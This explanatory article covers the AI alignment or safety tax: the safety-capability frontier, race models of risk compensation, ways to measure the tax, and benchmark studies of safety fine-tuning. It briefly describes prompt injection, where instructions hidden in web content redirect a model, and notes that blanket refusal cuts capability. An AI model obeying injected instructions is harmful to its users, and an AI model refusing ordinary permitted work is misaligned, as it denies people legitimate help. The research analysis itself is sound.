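# Measuring whether an AI safety technique lowers cost, raises the safety ceiling or improves capability

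## Three ways a safety technique can help

An AI safety technique is any change in how developers build or run an AI system that makes it less likely to cause harm. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, or put a second program between the chatbot and its user to block dangerous answers. Most of these techniques require money or computing time, or make the system less able to do useful work. Researchers call these burdens the alignment tax, or safety tax.

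A new safety technique can help in three ways. It may let developers reach a level of safety they could already achieve, but at a lower cost. It may let them reach a level of safety that was previously unattainable at any cost. Or it may make the safer system more capable than the unprotected one, which gives developers a commercial reason to want it. Published results can look alike in all three cases because the main result is usually a drop in failures on some test. To distinguish the cases, evaluators need to compare the results with what developers could already do.

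### How developers build a language model

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of data, much of it text from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users.

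Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One important kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, to make a product.

Developers can apply safety techniques at any of these stages. They can remove dangerous material before pretraining. During fine-tuning, they can use adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand attacks they construct, or "unlearning", which suppresses particular knowledge. After deployment, they can filter inputs and outputs, restrict what the model can do on a computer, or require a person to approve its actions. These techniques have different drawbacks. Filters need extra computation, unlearning also prevents some legitimate uses of the knowledge,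 and human approval is too slow for a service with millions of conversations. RLHF's effects on safety and usefulness are hard to separate because developers use it to make models both more helpful and less harmful, often in the same training run.

### Benchmarks and failure rates

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, such as graduate-level science questions or programming problems. Capability here means how well a model performs useful tasks in general, and researchers usually estimate it by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

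Safety is usually measured by a failure rate, the share of test cases in which the system does something harmful or forbidden. For example, AI developers have published success rates for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. They reported how often attackers succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over that period but stayed fairly high. Such rates depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time, and either figure could accurately be called a failure rate.

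*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes capability research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. One success establishes a capability, but passing any number of tests doesn't establish that a harmful behaviour is absent. The paper therefore treats the 0.1% of cases that a model failed as more informative than its score of 99.9%. If those failures all came from one way of phrasing a request, an attacker who learned the phrasing would succeed nearly every time, and the average would be a poor guide to the danger. A failure rate always depends on the set of tests used, and so does any measure built on it.

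### The safety-capability frontier

Take one base model and a fixed budget of money and computation. Each known technique, or combination of techniques, turns the base model into a system with some capability *k* and some failure rate *f*. The safety-capability frontier is the function

*h*(*k*) = the lowest *f* among known systems whose capability is at least *k*.

As *k* rises, *h*(*k*) never falls, because requiring more capability only rules systems out. Economists would call this a Pareto frontier. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, defines the frontier in the standard way, as the points where any gain in capability requires some loss of alignment, and vice versa. A system inside the frontier is "dominated", meaning that some other known system is better on one count and no worse on the other, so a developer has no reason to choose the dominated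 one.

The same paper also gives a single number, the capability gained divided by the alignment lost. This ratio is useful for tracking one system through successive rounds of improvement, but it doesn't show where the system sits on the two axes. A gain of 10 points for 0.5 units of lost alignment and a gain of 2 points for 0.1 units both give a ratio of 20, although the first system has lost five times as much alignment. Sorting safety techniques into kinds therefore requires looking at both axes.

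The lowest value of *h* corresponds to the safety ceiling, the highest level of safety that known techniques can reach at any cost. Safety is high where failures are low, so raising the ceiling means lowering this minimum. The minimum should cover only systems capable enough to be worth running, because a model that refuses every request never produces a harmful answer and would otherwise put the ceiling at perfect safety. The minimum capability to require is a matter of judgment, and a claim about the ceiling can depend on it.

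### Cost reductions, ceiling gains and performance-enhancing safety

A new technique adds new systems to the known ones and so may change *h*. The three kinds of progress are then:

- A **cost reduction** lowers *h* at some level of capability but leaves its minimum where it was.
- A **ceiling gain** lowers the minimum.
- **Performance-enhancing safety** produces a system with more capability than the unprotected model and no more failures.

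Suppose an unprotected model fails in 10% of test cases. With existing techniques, developers can cut the failure rate to 2% by giving up 5 points on a capability scale, or to 1% by giving up 12 points. They can't get it below 1%, however much capability they give up. Researchers then develop three new techniques.

| System | Capability against the unprotected model | Failure rate | Kind of progress |
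|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0 | 10% | |
| Existing, moderate | −5 | 2% | |
| Existing, heavy | −12 | 1% | |
| A | −1 | 2% | Cost reduction |
| B | −8 | 0.1% | Ceiling gain |
| C | +3 | 2% | Cost reduction and performance-enhancing |

Technique A makes no new level of safety possible. A developer could already have a 2% failure rate, and now pays 1 point for it instead of 5. For anyone who needs fewer than 1% of cases to fail, A is useless. Technique B is expensive, and a developer content with 2% would ignore it, yet it reaches a failure rate ten times lower than anything before it. (B also makes the old 1% level cheaper, since 8 points now get a developer past it. It still counts as a ceiling gain because the minimum has moved.)

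Technique C is both a cost reduction and performance-enhancing. It is a cost reduction because it lowers the cost of a 2% failure rate without changing the 1% minimum, and it is performance-enhancing because it beats the unprotected model on capability. It also makes A obsolete, since it has the same failure rate and scores 4 points higher on capability. Under these definitions, no technique can be both a cost reduction and a ceiling gain, but either can also be performance-enhancing. For example, a technique that reached a 0.5% failure rate while adding a point of capability would be a performance-enhancing ceiling gain.

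Measurements from real systems bring two complications. The first is that developers combine techniques. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes products that combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs, because one layer may catch what another misses. Suppose A is a filter that achieves a 2% failure rate alone. If it stops half of the failures that get past the heaviest existing protection, the combination reaches 0.5%, and A has raised the ceiling after all. If A stops only failures that the existing protection already stops, the combination stays at 1%. Testing A alone cannot show which of these is true.

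The other complication is that C's extra 3 points count as performance-enhancing safety only if C caused them. If its developers also gave the model more ordinary training, the unprotected baseline model might have gained as much from that training alone. Presenting a capability gain as a safety advance is called safetywashing.

### Better technology and a larger budget

A developer can also make a product safer without a new technique. In the example, a company that has been shipping the unprotected model could accept the 5-point loss and reduce its failure rate from 10% to 2%. That would be an improvement for its users, but the company would only have chosen a different point on the same frontier.

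The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research's post *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes "safety tech improvements" from a "safety budget increase". Better technology gives a developer more safety for the same sacrifice of usefulness. A larger budget means that the developer sacrifices more usefulness, which at the extreme can include not deploying a model whose risks it cannot manage. Either or both could explain a fall in a product's published failure rate.

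The distinction is clearest when developers choose efficiently, taking the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. Redwood Research describes two situations in which they might. In one, the developer takes the risks seriously but is rushed because a less careful competitor is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks, but people with leverage over it, such as employees who could quit, extract concessions up to a certain total cost. If those people can choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that add the most safety for their cost. In both situations, lowering a technique's cost leads fairly directly to safer products. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding synthetic documents to a model's pretraining data, similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when its tax is low, counting both lost capability and the difficulty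 of implementing it.

This stops working when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. A company trying to quiet critics will adopt the cheapest measure that quiets them. A regulator has to choose its requirements in advance, partly based on what an inspector can verify. Redwood Research thinks such cases may well be the more important ones. In these cases, a technique that adds a lot of safety for its cost can lose to one that is easier to explain or require.

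A larger safety budget can leave much of the risk in place. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which three AI companies race from systems that can automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each company puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the assumed chance of catastrophe during this period is 75%. Raising the safety share to 25% at every company lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common rule on how much computing power all three put into capability research, set to serve their joint interest, lowers it to 4.1%.

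Part of the reason is diminishing returns. In Gan's baseline, half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Increasing the share fivefold therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The common rule helps by lengthening the period from 18 months to 69, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. They also mix the two levers somewhat, because Gan's companies spend the money on research, which improves the technology. Still, they show how a fivefold increase in safety spending could leave most of the danger in place.

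### Why cheaper safety may not mean less risk

The kind of progress matters most when developers respond to it by changing what they build. In December 2022 the research organisation GovAI published an interactive model of this, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, by Trager, Bova and colleagues. It begins with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems at low cost and tell every company and government about it. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy some years later are as risky as before.

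The answer in the model is risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains it with a curve similar to the frontier above. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster occurs. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance fixed would be safer. But its rivals have the breakthrough too, and each company can use it to build something more powerful at the old level of risk. In the running example, a company that used the 5-point method switches to technique A and recovers 4 points of capability, while its system still fails in 2% of cases. The public is then worse off if a more capable system does more damage when it fails.

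Risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. In the model, competition among AI companies can eliminate the benefit of a safety technique. Total risk can even rise, though only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

Competition makes the effect worse, but it can occur with only one developer. Suppose the developer deploys capability *C*, the state of safety knowledge is *S*, and the chance of avoiding disaster is *e*^(−*C*/*S*). The developer earns *C* if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its expected payoff is *C* × *e*^(−*C*/*S*). That is largest at *C* = *S*, where the chance of avoiding disaster is *e*^(−1), or about 37%. If *S* doubles, the developer maximizes its payoff by doubling *C*, so the chance of avoiding disaster stays at 37% and all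 of the safety progress goes into capability.

The result changes if capability has a limit. Say the developer cannot go above *C* = 10, because anything more powerful is prohibitively expensive. While *S* is below 10, safety research leaves the risk unchanged, as before. Once *S* passes 10, the developer cannot raise *C* in response, so further progress does reduce risk. At *S* = 20, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 61%. Trager and colleagues' model has a similar limit, called a performance boundary. Modeling Cooperation draws the surprising conclusion that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, since such companies are already at the boundary and cannot push performance further. Companies that are holding back somewhat can respond to a small improvement by going faster, so only a large one is sure to make them safer.

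Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety work helps researchers develop technology that pushes the performance boundary outward. If it does, some compensation returns, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary. In the calculation above, if the work that raises *S* to 20 also moves the limit from 10 to 12, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 55%. That is lower than the 61% from a pure safety gain but still much higher than the 37% without the safety work.

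A later race model allows more directly for safety and performance to support each other. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company divide its computing power between the two. The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ),

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is the performance of its system, and *A* and α describe how productive safety spending is. The size of the safety tax depends on θ. Take a company with odds of 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, that doubles its performance without spending more on safety. With θ = 1 its odds halve and the chance falls to about 82%. With θ = 0 nothing changes. With θ = −1 the odds double and the chance rises to about 95%. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a product for which θ might be low or negative, because few people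 will buy a car that drives well and is not safe.

A technique like A corresponds to a larger *A* in this formula, since the same spending then yields better odds. Technique B has no counterpart because the formula has no safety ceiling to raise. For any fixed level of performance, *s* grows without limit as *X* grows, so a company with enough computing power can always reach any level of safety it wants.

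## How the cost of alignment is defined and put in common units

The race models take the safety tax as given. In a real system, someone has to measure it, and the result depends on what counts as a cost, which model is the baseline, and how safe the finished model is.

### From a delay to a tax

The cost of alignment was first described as extra development time. In *aligning adds time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two projects to build a very advanced AI, one that takes every possible shortcut and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would need at least three, and if it took ten, at least twelve. The argument rests mostly on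 analogies, such as NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line of code. But it has an explicit baseline, because both projects have the same ideas about building capable AI and similar computing resources.

In a talk in August 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" as a tax and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. This is the earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *alignment tax* gives two ways to deal with it, which are getting developers to bear it and reducing it. These correspond roughly to Redwood Research's distinction between a larger safety budget and better safety technology.

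Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the cost into three parts. Jan Leike was then working on alignment at OpenAI.

- The performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who rate its outputs.
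- The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a version aligned well enough to release.

Leike's example was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Leike roughly guessed that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from. Development took about nine months, which OpenAI later cut to about three by reusing data and code. Leike didn't expect that saving to last, since people will struggle to evaluate the work of more capable models and developers will need new methods to train them.

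The three taxes matter to different degrees in different situations. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already made a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. If the first system to reach some level of ability gains a decisive advantage, a project that arrives 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In an ordinary market, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch easily. A company that uses its own AI for alignment research could accept a much higher tax. If that research would cost 1% of the new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%.

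### The choice of baseline

Researchers usually measure the performance tax by subtraction. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write it as

*F* = *C*(baseline model) − *C*(aligned model),

where *C* is the average score on a set of capability benchmarks. A positive *F* is a loss. Their baseline is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through fine-tuning to follow instructions. It averages 76.86 on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, coding and mathematics. After training on a full set of human judgments about which answers are less harmful, it averages 71.44, so the tax is 5.42 points.

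Kim and colleagues' method, BALIGN, trains on a selected 5% of the data and loses much less. The model trained for harmlessness this way scores 75.93, a tax of 0.93. A model trained with BALIGN only for helpfulness scores 76.00, so the tax on harmlessness is 0.07 when that model is the baseline. The first figure measures how much the score drops from giving the model this extra training at all, and the second measures how much it drops from training for harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Someone who wants to know the tax on safety probably wants the second.

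Leike measures the alignment tax against the pretrained model, which can make the tax look very low because pretrained models haven't been trained to be helpful and are hard to use. Human evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. By that measure the tax was heavily negative, although InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks.

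*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six pretrained models with their chat versions on a test of economics knowledge. The pretrained models generally did better, but for some models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller or occasionally reversed. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) defines the alignment tax as the cost of alignment only, and treats making a system competent as a separate problem. These comparisons don't isolate that tax, because the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions.

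A company's previous release is an even worse baseline, because other improvements made during the year can hide the effect of safety training. Suppose last year's model scored 74, and this year's scores 80 before safety training and 77 after it. The tax is −3 points compared with last year's model, and the company could advertise a safer and more capable product, but the tax is +3 points compared with the same model before safety training.

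### The choice of tests

Even with a fixed baseline, the choice of tests can change the sign of the result. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two models with an added component that aligns them, at strength settings of 0 and 2. The changes below are from 0 to 2.

| Test | What it covers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | +0.23 | −2.08 |
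| CMMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in Chinese | +0.48 | −1.35 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −2.27 | −16.72 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | +6.78 | +4.68 |

Averaged over all four tests, the tax is 3.9 points for Qwen and −1.3 for Llama. Llama's apparent capability gain comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* attributes the improvement there to the alignment training itself, which rewarded honesty. TruthfulQA therefore at least partly measures the benefit of alignment, so it shouldn't also be counted as reducing the cost. Without it, the tax is 6.7 for Qwen and 0.5 for Llama. Leaving out GSM8K instead would give Qwen a tax of −0.4, hiding a loss of almost 17 points in mathematics.

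Averaging also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another. Going from 50% to 55% on a school arithmetic test may be easy, while going from 90% to 95% on a research mathematics test may take years. Some tests don't use percentages. Researchers have therefore tried to convert performance losses into a common unit, usually computation.

### Converting a loss into extra computation

Leike proposed measuring how much more inference computation the aligned model needs to perform as well as the baseline. Inference computation is the computation used to run a model after training. One way to use more of it is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and a scoring method picks the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match one answer from the baseline, it uses twice the computation, so the alignment tax is 100%.

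Leike's second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. The post gives its tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but the rule in the first example gives 30%. The model writes one answer on 90% of tasks and four on the rest, an average of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 answers per task, compared with 1 for the baseline. A tax of 40% would be right only if the model first wrote one answer to every task, then discarded it on the difficult 10% and wrote four new ones.

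This unit converts directly into money, unlike benchmark points, but it works only for losses that more attempts can repair. Suppose a baseline solves 75% of problems and an aligned model solves 50%. If the aligned model has an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every problem, and the scoring method always recognises a correct answer, at least one of two attempts succeeds 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. Matching the baseline then takes twice as many attempts, so the tax is 100%. Suppose instead that the aligned model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, perhaps because it has forgotten something or refuses to answer. Its benchmark score is the same 50%, but no number of attempts will raise it, so the tax is infinite.

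Training computation offers another unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, developed it to measure improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation *C*.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement added.
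3. Estimate the computation *C′* that an unimproved model would need to perform that well.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on that test as much as training with five times the computation would have. A tax can be measured the same way. If a safety-trained model performs like an untreated model trained with half as much computation, the tax is a factor of 2. This measure also covers forgotten knowledge, since training with less computation leaves a model with less knowledge.

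Two of Davidson and colleagues' estimates show why the conversion matters, because the same 5-point loss corresponds to quite different cuts in training computation. On one mathematics benchmark, about 200 times more computation raised the score by 20 points. If each doubling adds the same number of points, losing 5 points is like cutting training computation by a factor of 200^(5/20), or about 3.8. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, 10 times more computation raised the score by about 15 points, so losing 5 points is like a cut by a factor of 10^(5/15), or about 2.2. These numbers are rough, and the HotpotQA figure comes from only two models, both with uncertain training budgets.

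Researchers still have to choose which tests to use for the conversion. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's training was worth increasing training compute by a factor of more than 3,900 when human raters judged how well it followed instructions, more than 130 on three other benchmarks, and little or nothing on many more. The largest figure is the least surprising, because the training optimised the model for human ratings. A huge factor can also mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on a test. Losing even one point on such a test would convert into an enormous tax, though users might never notice the loss.

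### Holding safety fixed

A developer can get a tax of zero by doing nothing, or a small one by doing very little, so the tax is meaningful only alongside the safety gained. Kim and colleagues' harmlessness experiment measures alignment as the share of held-out answer pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the answer people preferred. The original Llama model scores 45.25%. Training on all the data adds 8.67 points at a tax of 5.42, while training on a random 5% of it adds 7.00 points at a tax of 1.08.

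Random selection has one-fifth of the tax of full training, but it also produces a less aligned model, so it may just be a weaker version of the same training. Kim and colleagues state that they aim to maximise the alignment gain minus the capability loss. Random selection scores higher on that measure, 5.92 to 3.25, but the measure treats a point of alignment as equal to a point of capability, and nothing about the two scales makes them equal. Anyone who valued a point of alignment at more than about 2.6 points of capability would prefer full training. BALIGN avoids the problem here because it has a larger gain (10.82) and a smaller tax (0.93) than either.

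When no method wins on both counts, the comparison needs a fixed level of safety. In terms of the safety-capability frontier, the tax at failure rate *f* is

*T*(*f*) = *k*₀ − *k*(*f*),

where *k*₀ is the capability of the unprotected model and *k*(*f*) is the highest capability among known systems that fail in at most *f* of cases. In the running example, existing techniques give a tax of 5 points at a 2% failure rate and 12 points at 1%. Below 1% the tax is undefined, since no existing technique gets there. Technique C changes the tax at 2% from 5 to −3. A statement that safety costs 5 points is therefore incomplete, in the same way as a statement that a house costs £300,000 without saying which house.

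### A geometric theory of the tax

All of these measures require training the safer model first. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) suggests that the tax may be predictable beforehand from how a model stores information. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space. There would then be one direction in which the model becomes safer and another in which it becomes better at, say, mathematics.

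Safety training moves the model's representations by some amount in some direction. Young assumes that the size of the move is at most *B*, because common training methods penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. The safety gain Δ*S* is the distance moved along the safety direction, and the capability change Δ*C* is the distance moved along the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is *a*, the largest safety gain for a given capability change is

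Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos *a* + sin *a* √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

To see why, we can split the move into a part along the capability direction, with length Δ*C*, and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the second part has length at most √(*B*² − Δ*C*²). The safety direction has a component of cos *a* along the capability direction and sin *a* at right angles to it. Multiplying each part of the move by the matching component and adding the results gives the formula.

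Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space of capability directions. With a single capability, the tax rate is cos² *a*. When *a* is 60 degrees, the projection has length 0.5 and the tax rate is 0.25. With *B* = 1, the largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is sin 60°, or about 0.87. Without that constraint, the largest gain is 1, so a developer who holds capability fixed gives up about 13% of it.

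It is tempting to read that 13% as the price of protecting capability, but the rest of the curve shows otherwise.

| Capability change | Safety gain at 60° | Safety gain at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, the full safety gain also raises capability by 0.5. A developer who holds capability fixed therefore ends up with a system that is worse on both measures. Safety reduces capability only when the angle is above 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, the full safety gain lowers capability by 0.5, and holding capability fixed reduces the safety gain to 0.87. Yet the tax rate is 0.25 at both angles, because squaring removes the sign. At zero degrees, the formula gives Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together. Young nevertheless describes an angle near zero as the hard case,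 in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one. That description fits an angle near 180 degrees. Anyone using the theory to predict a loss of capability would therefore need the signed projection as well as the tax rate.

Young also considers how model size affects the tax rate. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If the directions were random, each unrelated capability would add 1/*d* to the tax rate on average, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 unrelated capabilities would add about 0.024, and doubling the dimensions would halve that. Other overlap would remain at any size because the tasks are related. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation does. One could test this by measuring whether the overlap for each task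 shrinks or levels off as models in the same family get larger.

The theory depends on several assumptions besides linearity. It treats the safety and capability directions as fixed, which is reasonable only for small changes, since a large change could rotate them. It describes average behaviour, while an attacker looks for the worst case, and Young expects the tax on resistance to attack to be higher. It also assumes that the safety direction represents safety. If the direction instead captured something like a habit of apologising, a model could move a long way along it without losing capability and be no safer.

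Young reports no experiments, but shows that several earlier results fit the theory, including results from methods that protect capability by restricting safety training to directions at right angles to capability. Young doesn't count these results as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) comes closest to testing Young's formula, though it covers only a handful of cases and doesn't test the formula itself. It is a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. In one case study, two steering methods harmed capability by different amounts, and the difference was consistent with how much each method overlapped with capability-related directions. The only fairly robust success among the cases also had low overlap. In another case, the steering kept pushing the model's internal activity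 in the intended direction under stress, but the model's behaviour still failed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* calls such internal measurements "informative but not decisive". They might warn a developer which capabilities are at risk, but the developer still has to build the safer model and test it to find the size of the loss.

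## What safety training costs in benchmark performance

Researchers have reported that safety training lowers benchmark scores by anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 points. The size of the drop depends largely on the training data and on whether the training protects what the model already knows.

### Early losses and repairs

InstructGPT is the best-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on tests of question answering, reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. The researchers reduced all of these drops by mixing ordinary pretraining text into RLHF, so that the model was trained to predict that text as well as to please human raters. Raters liked this model about as much as the version trained without the added text, but it still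 scored below GPT-3 on some reading comprehension and translation tests. A heavier penalty for drifting away from the starting model worked less well, lowering the reward without recovering all of the lost performance.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated these losses as forgetting and compared many ways to prevent it. One of the simplest did best. If θ₀ is the list of a model's weights before RLHF and θ₁ is the list afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

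(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Lowering α restores old skills partly by undoing the alignment, so averaging reduces the cost only if the averaged model outperforms other equally aligned models. Lin and colleagues found that it generally did, and that letting α differ between layers helped further.

Both studies used RLHF, which mixes helpfulness with safety. Later experiments trained models on safety data alone.

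### The Safety Tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. It mainly tested s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to hard problems. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B with five passes over 1,000 safety examples and compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain gives a long, specific chain of reasoning before the refusal.

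They measured reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (easier competition mathematics). For safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a classifier judge the answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
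| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points. The model ended up worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from, so it lost more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and left almost a third of the answers harmful. Neither dataset can be called better at a fixed level of safety, because the two reach very different levels. The models in the table rank in the same order by accuracy as by harmfulness, so none is both more accurate and less harmful than another.

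Two other reasoning models built on Qwen gave mixed results. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by 15.2 points and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 14.6 points and cut its harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.2%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1.0 point, or two of the test's 198 questions, but harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%.

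The experiment lacks a control for the style of the training text. DirectRefusal trains a model to think for only one sentence. A model that learned to think that briefly about everything would do badly at competition mathematics even if all 1,000 training questions had been harmless. Fine-tuning another copy of s1.1 on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would show how much of the 30.9-point loss is due to safety training itself. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written examples, and they note that reinforcement learning might behave differently.

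### Why safety training might reduce reasoning ability

One proposed cause of lower benchmark performance after safety training is forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that the weight changes that make a model safer overlap with the ones that support its older skills, so safety training partly erases those skills. They present forgetting as an important cause, but not the only one. If they are right, developers can reduce the loss by rehearsing old material, averaging weights, or blocking the changes that erase older skills.

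Safety training may also lower benchmark performance because the safety examples don't read like the model's own writing. Huang and colleagues suggest this because SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, and the DeepSeek model in their experiment lost the least performance when trained on it. The evidence is thin because that model also gained much less safety than s1.1 did, so SafeChain may simply have changed it less. The remedy for this would be reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers.

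The order of training could matter too. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, safety training comes last, and nothing in that stage rewards good reasoning. Developers could instead train on everything together, as Lambert and colleagues (2024) did with open models in *Tülu 3*, mixing safety examples with mathematics, coding and general conversation. When they removed the safety examples, most other skills stayed about the same, which suggests that the safety data had done little harm to them. These explanations are compatible, and mixing in reasoning data would help with both forgetting and order.

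### Training methods that protect capability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues' method, called OGPSA, corrects each training step. The gradient of the safety loss, *g*, determines the direction in which a step moves the weights. OGPSA also computes gradients on a small set of general examples, which show the directions that matter for existing skills. If *u* is one of those directions, with length 1, the corrected gradient is

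*g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*.

For example, if *g* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The correction removes the part that would have disturbed the old skill, and the rest still improves safety. For small steps, the loss on the general examples stays constant.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary safety training was supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tried the two older remedies, mixing in general data and averaging weights. The table shows average scores for their four safety tests and for their six capability tests. Higher numbers are better.

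| Training | Qwen safety | Qwen capability | Llama safety | Llama capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With general data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
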